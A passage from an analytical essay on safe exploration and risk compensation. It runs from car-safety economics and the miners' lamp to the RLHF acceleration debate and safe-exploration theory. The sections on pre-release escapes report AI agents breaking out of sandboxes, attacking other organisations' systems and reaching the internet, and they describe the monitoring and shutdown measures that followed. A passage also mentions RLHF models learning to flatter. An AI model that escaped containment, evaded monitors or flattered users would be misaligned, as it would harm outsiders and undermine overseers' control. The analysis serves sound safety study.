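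The economist Sam Peltzman tested that prediction against national statistics. He estimated how the death rate had varied with income, drinking, speed and other factors before the rules, projected that pattern forward to 1972, and compared it with actual deaths. Total deaths were about what he would have expected without the rules, with fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians. He argued that belts and padding make a crash less harmful to the driver, who then drives less carefully and puts pedestrians in more danger. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) concluded that drivers seemed to have taken somewhat more risk since the rules came in, a milder conclusion than the one he became famous for.

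Later researchers mostly found a smaller response. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman's offsetting deaths came from trends in published national data. Pedestrian deaths can rise for many reasons besides car design. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, cautioned that their estimates were imprecise, and the same caution applies to all the work that uses national totals.

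Reviews of the wider literature fall between Peltzman and Garbacz. An OECD expert group concluded in 1990 that drivers adapt to safety measures, which usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) reached a similar conclusion. Individual results range from no offset to a complete one, so there is no agreed percentage. Hedlund thought people were most likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure, when it affects them, when they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and when nobody stops them. A warehouse manager deciding how many robots to run would often meet all four conditions.

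Studies that find no risk compensation don't prove that it never happens. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell repeats a well-known thought experiment in which drivers slow down because their steering wheels have metal spikes pointing at their chests. He also notes that people may take years to learn that their cars have become safer, so a study that ends too soon will miss part of the response.

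### Taxi drivers and racing drivers

A study of a Munich taxi fleet could show what individual drivers did, which Peltzman's data could not. Some of the cabs had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, and the rest were identical except for their ordinary brakes. The company assigned most drivers to one type or the other at random. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* tested the hypothesis that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents, because drivers would offset the benefit by being less cautious.

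Over three years the fleet had 747 accidents, and the cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a cab had, rated the drivers with anti-lock brakes as cornering more sharply and keeping to their lane less well. The accident figures suggest that the drivers cancelled most of the benefit the engineers had expected. Because the difference was not significant, it can't show that anti-lock brakes do more harm than good, as the car website AutoSpies argues they may, citing taxi studies like this one.

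A Norwegian study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, while airbags made no clear difference. This fits Hedlund's conditions, since a driver can feel the brakes working every week but may never see the airbag. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* reports that Purdue University researchers looked at five years of accidents in Washington State and found that neither device reduced accidents or injuries. But private drivers choose their own cars, and someone who expects to drive fast in the rain has more reason to pay for better brakes, so the drivers with anti-lock brakes may already have been more inclined to take risks. The Munich company's random assignment largely removed that problem.

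Compensation has been strongest in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Trammell's explanation for similar results in the American NASCAR series is that driving slightly faster noticeably raises a racer's chance of winning. Ordinary commuters have less to gain from driving recklessly, since it saves them only a few minutes.

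### More of the activity

These studies provide little evidence about whether people use a technology more when it becomes safer, as with the manager who buys thirty more robots. Peltzman analysed deaths per mile driven, so his method left out any extra miles. The Munich researchers compared cabs that worked the same hours in the same conditions, and the number of Grands Prix in a season doesn't depend on how safe the cars are. This literature therefore provides no figure for exposure, the $e$ in the earlier formula.

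Suppose a safety rule would halve deaths per mile if drivers behaved as before, but they drive faster, which cancels a quarter of the gain. Deaths per mile then fall by 37.5%. If safer cars also persuade people to drive 10% further, total deaths still fall by 31%. Now suppose a robot fleet's injuries per hour also fall by 37.5%, but its owner triples its hours. Total injuries rise by 88%, while a study of injuries per hour would still show a 37.5% improvement.

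Most American households already had a car in the 1960s, and few of them probably drove much more because dashboards were padded. Safety improvements should increase use more where danger is the main thing limiting it. Trammell suggests that heroin is much less widely used than alcohol, although apparently more enjoyable, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. Danger similarly limits the use of robots that nobody will allow near people.

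#### The miners' safety lamp

The miners' lamp is the best-known historical example of a safety device opening up a dangerous activity. Coal seams give off methane, which can explode when it meets a naked flame. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy surrounded a lamp's flame with fine wire gauze, which carries heat away so quickly that gas burning inside the lamp doesn't normally ignite the gas outside. Mine owners in north-east England soon adopted the lamp.

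Twenty years later, a parliamentary committee on mining accidents counted 447 deaths in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it. The committee attributed the rise partly to increased coal production and partly to owners using the lamp to work seams that had previously been too gassy to mine.

These figures are weak evidence, though, that the lamp raised total deaths. Deaths rose by 20%, but historians' estimates suggest that the region's coal output grew somewhat more, so deaths per ton probably fell a little. Nobody knows how much of the growth in output depended on the lamp, since demand for coal was rising anyway. Record-keeping before 1815 was poor, and if clerks missed more deaths then than later, part of the recorded increase is not real. A strong draught could also blow the lamp's flame through the gauze, and the light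 was so dim that some miners went back to candles.

The committee's account of the gassy seams is good evidence that the lamp changed where people mined. Showing that the lamp killed more people than it saved would require a comparable coalfield that didn't use it, and none existed.

### Human feedback and chatbots

The nearest case within AI is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method of training language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it helpful, and it may follow a question with three more questions. Developers usually train it next on good answers that people have written. In RLHF, people then compare pairs of the model's answers and say which they prefer, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their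 choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Exploration is harmless here because a bad trial answer goes to the reward model, not to a customer.

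Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who disputed Critch's release rule, joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on RLHF there until the start of 2021, beginning with simple simulated tasks. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the same year, started a team that applied RLHF to language models, and Christiano later took over the team. Christiano wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't assess alone.

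OpenAI turned its research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into a product. In the company's tests, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

#### Christiano's assessment

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended that research. He argued that researchers can't learn much about a method's failures until somebody builds it, and that many of the more ambitious safety proposals need the same components. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there. That would bring powerful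 AI closer by perhaps a few days.

He gave three reasons for such a small figure. He thought RLHF wasn't very important to a company's revenue, because training on good written answers worked nearly as well. He thought somebody else would certainly have developed it as its commercial value grew. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what language models could do, making progress more abrupt once people found out.

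#### The critics' answer

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under the post that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved much since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

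The gap between Habryka and Christiano narrowed once they agreed on what they were measuring. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and believed RLHF was responsible for half of the effect, which would make its share four to eight weeks. Both men were guessing, but even Habryka, the critic, estimated a delay of only weeks. He was more worried that the release had drawn in large companies he considered less careful, which would make AI harder to regulate.

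In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. In the later discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka took Sydney to be a model trained on good answers but without RLHF. He called it "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a lot. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney also repeated itself, which other models without RLHF did not do, so Microsoft may have trained it badly.

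One participant suggested that RLHF is only slightly better than written examples at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, both men were partly right. RLHF may have added little to what the model could do while removing the problem that kept companies from releasing it, which is what critics say about safe exploration.

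#### Later views

By October 2023, Christiano had conceded more, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast that alignment makes AI systems much more usable and that people would not build them if it were bad enough. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful because it sped up AI, but much less harmful than a general acceleration, because it had also prompted governments to start preparing. He estimated that if AI development lost a year in 2023, faster progress later would make up half to two thirds of it. He still thought alignment work was worth doing, because it would substantially reduce the risk of AI systems taking control while bringing AI forward by less than a year.

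He also pointed out that the dispute depends on whether extra time has uses besides alignment research. If it had none, it would make no sense to skip that research to gain time. Alignment work can do net harm only if time is also useful for things such as writing laws and building institutions, which is why Critch wanted it.

In *What just happened?*, a much harsher reassessment, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that safety researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities. Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and includes himself in the criticism. He expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by assuming somebody else would do it if they didn't. But he writes that the most likely candidates were also researchers nominally motivated by alignment, who were making the same excuse. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on the company's early chatbot: "You needed RLHF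 to build a real chatbot".

Ngo cites the fact that InstructGPT outperformed a much larger model as evidence against Christiano's view that training on written examples would have worked nearly as well. As Ngo understands OpenAI's paper, the larger model had already been trained on such examples. If it had not, the result shows only that some training in following instructions is better than none. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, told Ngo that InstructGPT may also have learned the tastes of the people who judged it.

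A further problem for the defence is that, according to Ngo, the more ambitious methods RLHF was supposed to lead to never arrived, to a first approximation. Christiano had already admitted in 2023 that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so he could have waited. RLHF also created some trouble, because a model that learns from approval may learn to flatter. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for this reason, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) discusses the company's account.

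Ngo is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and that neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He argues partly that people, especially inside AI companies, easily deceive themselves about what would have happened without their work. Safe-exploration researchers could make the same mistake, but the risk of self-deception is equally a reason to distrust a critic's confident estimate of the harm.

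### From chatbots back to robots

RLHF made products better for nearly everyone who used them, so companies would have wanted it even if they cared nothing about safety. Researchers call what developers give up to make an AI system safe the *alignment tax*, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this tax can be negative when safety work also makes the system more useful. RLHF is the obvious example. Most constraints on exploration make the system less useful, as in Safety Gym, where the penalty methods gave up most of the reward. A robot maker has little reason to adopt such a method unless it needs permission to let the robot learn, or wants to stop the robot from breaking things.

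A few methods are more like RLHF. Wendl and colleagues' race car ended up with twice the reward of its cautious starting policy, and a firm might well pay for that improvement even if it didn't care about safety. The comparison with RLHF is therefore more useful for judging individual methods than the whole field.

Trammell distinguishes two ways RLHF could have raised risk. It may have helped companies build more capable models, and it may have made them comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back. A constraint that slows a robot down can't do much to make the robot more capable, but it can still make a company comfortable releasing it, and a slower robot that is allowed near people may sell better than a fast one that has to stay behind a fence.

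The argument about substitutes also applies to safe exploration, and makes it look less important than RLHF. Christiano and Habryka had to guess whether written examples would have produced an equally successful chatbot, because ChatGPT's makers used RLHF. There is less need to guess about robots, because developers have already used substitutes. The makers of four-legged robots trained them in simulators and sold them, and the teams training robot arms mostly relied on a person standing nearby. If those substitutes stop being good enough, for instance because a fleet has to learn in hundreds of warehouses at once, safe exploration could affect release dates as much as Habryka believed RLHF did.

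## Training accidents and catastrophic risk

Critch gave robustness research one of his lowest marks because he thought it did little to prevent extinction. The worst outcomes in the robot experiments were a bumped tyre or a stuffy room. Safe exploration would matter more if it also prevented irreversible harm, which theorists have shown that learning by trial and error can cause. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models because of how its models had behaved before release.

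### Traps

A robot can learn from a mistake only if it survives it. Suppose a warehouse robot is either working or wrecked. While it works, it can take a known route for 0.5 points a trip or try a ramp it has never used. The ramp might be a shortcut worth 1 point a trip, or it might end at the edge of a loading dock, in which case the robot falls off and never earns anything again.

The two warehouses look identical until the robot tries the ramp. A robot that never tries it gives up half a point per trip in the good warehouse, but one that tries it even once in the bad warehouse loses everything, so no learning rule does as well as possible in both. Let $p$ be the probability that the warehouse is the bad one. Trying the ramp earns a long-run average of $1-p$ points per trip, compared with half a point for avoiding it, so a robot designed only to maximize average reward should try the ramp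 whenever $p$ is below one half. People under the dock, who could be hurt in an accident, would want a stricter rule.

Random exploration does even worse. If the robot randomly picks the ramp on 2.5% of its passes, it has an 8% chance of surviving 100 passes in the bad warehouse.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the learner can always get from any state to any other. In such a world every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption and studied learners with a very broad guarantee. In any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such a learner must eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up:

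$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1, for every such world }\nu.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the learner's history before step $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is its expected future reward, and $V^{*}$ is the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from the same point. The guarantee sounds undemanding because it ignores past losses. The wrecked robot counts as optimal, even though its expected future reward is zero, because no other policy could do better in its place.

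Meeting even this guarantee is dangerous. Suppose the learner tries an action a few times and then never tries it again. In some possible world consistent with everything it has seen, one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever, so the guarantee fails in that world. To meet the guarantee, the learner must therefore keep trying every action forever. If each try has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At 1% per try, that bound is about 37% after 100 tries and less than 1% after 500.

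Cohen and colleagues proved that, for such a learner, any event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the learner to cause. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-perfect reward forever. If the event is the learner's own destruction, they call the alternative incapacitation, because an autopilot that has no way to crash a plane also has little ability to fly it. The result also covers events that hurt people, such as a learner blacking out a city, provided the learner keeps getting chances to cause them.

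Cohen and colleagues contrast this with self-driving car crashes, which one might expect to go away as AI advances. They think the problem of safe exploration is fundamental and will remain. If so, commercial work on reliability won't solve it, and Critch's reason for a low mark applies less well. But the theorem is weaker support for that view than it first appears, because it doesn't specify when the disaster will happen and applies only to learners guaranteed to behave optimally in every conceivable world. Few developers would want that guarantee. A warehouse firm, for example, would give it up to prevent its robot from driving off the loading dock.

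A learner without the guarantee can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or gives nothing forever. At the start there is a 25% chance that the risky action gives a reward immediately, so a single try is worth about 0.59 and the learner takes it. If a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the learner sticks with the safe action. This is sensible, but the learner stops because another try would lower its own expected reward. The calculation includes danger to others only if a designer adds it.

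### Asking a mentor or assuming the worst

Cohen and colleagues proposed a learner called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when the mentor's choice is likely to be more informative. They proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. In a small simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the learners with the broad guarantee.

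The mentor needn't be skilled but must not act recklessly. In the warehouse, the mentor could be a forklift driver who knows where the ramp goes. If the driver never uses the ramp, the robot may never discover a good shortcut, because Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor.

Saunders and colleagues had a human block dangerous actions instead of choosing every exploratory one. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is better when the human can recognise the danger, because it interferes less. They doubt that it is better in complicated settings. People avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if a machine proposed one.

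Another remedy is pessimism. The learner keeps a set of worlds that fit its experience, finds each policy's worst result across them, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best. While the bad warehouse remains in the set, the ramp's worst result is 0 and the known route's is 0.5, so the robot stays on the route. If it sees the forklift driver come back up the ramp with a load, it can rule out the bad warehouse and start using the ramp. A mentor can therefore make a pessimistic learner less cautious. Both ETH Zurich race cars used pessimistic estimates of cost. But a learner can only be pessimistic about dangers that appear in its set of worlds.

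Knowing when to ask for help has proved difficult in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall, because nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from reaching the wall.

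Plaut's team then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared ways of deciding when it should. The two best rules were simple: ask when the agent has no clear favourite among its next moves, or ask with a fixed probability at every step, which mostly catches agents that have been busy for too long. Several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control. Plaut calls the results moderate at best, and points out that asking at random steps works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game. An agent with a harmful goal could do the damage before it asked for help.

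Plaut also accepts that an agent with goals opposed to its developers' could avoid asking for help. Plaut proposes using requests for help during training, so that the agent stays uncertain about its objective and has a reason to ask. This isn't meant to catch an agent that is already hostile.

### Accidents and a system's own ends

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI alignment researchers, argued about a similar gap in 2019 and 2020. Hubinger wrote that current safe-exploration research tends to focus on avoiding traps, but he was more worried about an advanced system that explores to pursue its own goals.

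Their argument depended on whether exploration helps in the same episode or in later ones. An *episode* is one run from a fresh start. Exploration *within* an episode means gathering information to use later in that run, as when the warehouse robot looks down an aisle before choosing a route. Exploration *across* episodes means trying something in one run so that later runs go better, as when the robot tries the ramp today and training uses the result to improve tomorrow's policy. A policy can learn to look down the aisle because looking earns more reward in that run. The training algorithm is usually what makes the robot try the ramp, for instance through random moves.

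Hubinger thought random exploration was easier to make safe than learned exploration. If the policy is safe without random moves, adding them is safe on average as long as the environment is safe, and making the environment safe is ordinary engineering. That reasoning fails if the system has learned what to explore, because it might choose experiments that help its own goals at people's expense.

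Shah objected that "safe exploration" already meant, in machine learning, that the agent doesn't make harmful mistakes even by accident, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. He also questioned how Hubinger's problem would arise, because deep RL normally trains a policy to do well in the current episode and so doesn't favor giving up reward now for knowledge that helps only in a later one. Hubinger replied that an agent with a fixed goal should want training to make it better at pursuing that goal. Shah remained unconvinced and asked for a specific environment and algorithm. Hubinger said he had mainly been thinking of systems that keep learning while in use, where episodes aren't clearly separated.

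Hubinger also doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful category. Shah agreed about powerful systems, because the definition depends on an engineer outside the system who can say what counts as a mistake. Shah still found the category useful for present-day problems, such as training a self-driving car without any collisions, where engineers know what to avoid and can build that knowledge into the training.

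Shah had the stronger argument about terminology, and his question about the mechanism was fair. But his concession matters more here. He agreed with Critch that the usual notion of safe exploration stops making sense for very powerful systems, which were Critch's concern. A shield designed to detect collisions, for example, does not protect against a plan that its designers never imagined.

### Escapes before release

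Language models that use tools have since made the problem less hypothetical. Developers train and test these models on computing tasks inside a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep their actions from affecting the outside world.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls on their sandbox and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds took part in the attack, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites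 in the United States and Australia.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's first response. OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It also moved risky work into stronger isolation and extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

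Those measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent training on a search task was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

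Detection worked much better than shutdown. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under the August rules, staff were supposed to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

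OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of the new arrangements. A detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes its three stages.

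| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and the strongest models keep testing the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control fails. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review.

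The 35 seconds start when the shutdown order is given, so the new shutdown doesn't reduce the time it takes to notice a problem. In September, noticing took up to 15 minutes, which may be long enough for a fast agent to do serious damage. The new shutdown would have removed most of the two and a half hours that followed.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI itself. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published independent reports on the July incident. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI may therefore have left some incidents undisclosed, and other developers may have done the same.

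### Security engineering or safe exploration?

The incidents don't fit neatly with either side of the Hubinger–Shah exchange. In the September escape, the agent was apparently looking for answers to its assigned task, which is exploration within an episode. Training rewards that kind of search, and the engineers failed to block one of the places it could lead. A random action didn't cause the escape, and the public accounts can be explained without a secret goal.

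Most of what OpenAI changed is ordinary security engineering. Companies isolated untrusted programs, restricted network access and hired people to attack their defences long before RL agents needed these measures. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The detectors that inspect a model's internal activity come from newer AI research, mostly on monitoring. OpenAI's August post covers isolation, monitoring and alignment in some detail but doesn't mention safe exploration or constrained learning.

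Some of OpenAI's safeguards resemble methods from safe-exploration research. OpenAI asks staff who use its coding agent to turn on a check that evaluates risky operations and refers them back to the user, much as a shield intervenes before a robot acts. Changing the reward to discourage unsafe behaviour resembles the penalties used in safe exploration. These similarities don't show that OpenAI's engineers took the ideas from safe-exploration papers, since a security engineer could have thought of either.

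Sandboxing still has a place in the theory. Cohen and colleagues' theorem leaves two possibilities for any harmful event, and a perfect sandbox would ensure the better one by preventing the learner from ever causing the event. Sandboxing is also what Hubinger called standard engineering, because it makes the surroundings safe enough for exploration, as simulators did for walking robots. But unlike a simulated robot, which can't act outside its simulator, a language-model agent runs on real computers and can look for ways out of its sandbox.

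The constrained methods tested on robots are also poorly suited to preventing harm this serious. In a hypothetical training run of a million episodes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous escape, the chance of at least one escape is 63%, but the average penalty per episode barely rises. A limit on that average would therefore allow this level of risk. Developers would need to limit the chance of any escape in the whole run, which would require estimating a probability too small to observe in tests.

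According to 日本時事新聞, one of OpenAI's reasons for strict controls during research is that models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one. In one project, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If each agent asked for help once an hour and a person needed three minutes to answer, the project would need 500 people answering questions at all times.

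Safe-exploration researchers identified this problem early and explained why it is hard, but they seem to have supplied few of the tools now in use. This counts against the claim that the field mainly serves companies' deployment plans, but it also means the field deserves little credit for containing these models.

### Models held back from release

In late September, OpenAI reportedly dropped plans to release a new model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026). Under the policy OpenAI published in November, the safety review before each new stage covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞.

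Safety during training arguably prevents harm that has nothing to do with a release date. The model mainly responsible for the July break-ins was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Stronger containment at OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face, whatever happened to OpenAI's products. The threshold argument leaves this harm out. The damage so far has been limited to break-ins and leaked data, but the same failure with a more capable model could be much worse.

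The other reading is that solving the problem allows the stronger models to be released. OpenAI has already come close to this with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for its ability to find and exploit security flaws, the first model to receive that rating, and said that it needed stronger safeguards. Astra models have since reached the public. The September pause followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Training stopped because containment had failed, and resumed after OpenAI repaired it.

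This is better evidence for the claim about timing than anything from robotics, because work stopped for lack of safety and started again once safety improved. But the repair was to a network restriction, and it brought forward training. It's also uncertain what OpenAI would have done without a good repair. If it would have stayed paused, the repair added to the risk from later training, but if pressure from competitors would have made it resume anyway, the repair removed some danger without changing when training resumed. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, which makes a very long one seem less likely.

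Safe-exploration methods differ in how much harm they prevent and how much they speed up deployment. Better isolation protects outsiders while a model trains, but it ends when staff or customers start to use the model, so it does little by itself to make a release acceptable. A method that made the model cautious enough to ask before doing anything it couldn't undo would keep working after release. It would prevent the most harm and also do the most to speed up the deployment of strong models.

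A company can use a model internally without releasing it. Under OpenAI's scheme, a model in internal deployment can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes the move out of isolation as a major change in risk because the model's actions then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. A company could postpone a release for a year and still run thousands of copies in its own research, in which case the release date would be a poor measure of exposure.

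OpenAI now wants other developers to accept such limits too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require each developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past an agreed level of capability, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal leaves open where that level is and how to pass the check. If every developer had to stop at the agreed level, a safety method that passed the check would let all of them move to the next one, and its effect on total risk would depend on how demanding the check was.

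## Ways to judge whether a safety technique lowers total risk

Foundations and government agencies that pay for safety research have to choose what to fund before accident data are available. Researchers have proposed several ways to make these choices more systematically. None is specific to safe exploration, but funders can apply all of them to it.

### Getting the protection first

The oldest of these ideas is *differential technology development*, which means delaying technologies that raise a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, philanthropists and companies.

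In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg starts from Bostrom's conjecture that unless research stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology can provide. Bans would then only delay a technology, and Sandberg finds that they tend to fail when it is cheap to develop, hard to monitor and much in demand. Most robot-learning software fits that description. But people can still influence the order in which inventions arrive. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, for example, European ships might not have brought such deadly epidemics to the Americas.

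Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology:

- A *safety technology* changes the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station.
- A *defensive technology* leaves the dangerous thing alone and protects people from it. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers fits this description.
- A *substitute technology* provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does.

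A constraint on what the warehouse robot may try is a safety technology, a fence is a defensive technology, and training in a simulator is a substitute for learning on the floor. A good enough simulator removes the need for the constraint. Fences have narrower uses because, as Sandberg notes, isolating a machine from people rules out many of its most valuable applications.

Research can speed up deployment and still lower total risk if it shortens the time people are exposed without protection. Suppose robots would start learning among warehouse staff in year 4, and a dependable way to prevent collisions would arrive in year 8. Staff would then spend four years unprotected. If research brings the method forward to year 5, but companies start in year 2 because of an early version, staff are unprotected for three years. If companies start immediately, staff are unprotected for five.

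Protection can also come too late in a single product's life. In the 1960s the United States began putting code locks on its nuclear weapons. Sandberg recounts that the military resented the locks, delayed using them for years and may have set the codes to all zeros.

To use this approach, a funder needs to know when each technology would arrive without help and how far funding would shift those dates. Sandberg adds that a technical solution works best when it acts directly on the cause of the harm, people agree on how to measure success, and engineers can build on something that already exists.

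#### Can anyone foresee the effects?

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. If the censors could miss this use, a funder can hardly expect to predict what a paper on constrained learning will lead to.

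Sandberg tells this story himself, but he argues that some effects are much easier to predict than others. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to learn from the first users. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

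A warehouse robot meets these conditions fairly well because its main danger is a collision, and a company can watch what happens at its first ten sites before it equips the next hundred. Reinforcement learning as a whole does not, and Sandberg expects the approach to work poorly for general-purpose technologies. A funder can therefore predict the effects of a collision limit for one kind of robot better than the effects of a general safe-learning algorithm, although researchers mostly publish general algorithms.

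Sandbrink and colleagues present the idea only as one way to generate options, which funders should then weigh against everything else. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea and again concludes only that foreseeing effects and changing the timing are "sometimes viable".

### Measuring side effects on capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) address the narrower problem that a method meant to make an AI system safer may also make it more capable, which they call a *capabilities externality*. A more capable system, they note, may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage. They want safety researchers to improve safety more than ordinary progress would, preferably without adding to general capability.

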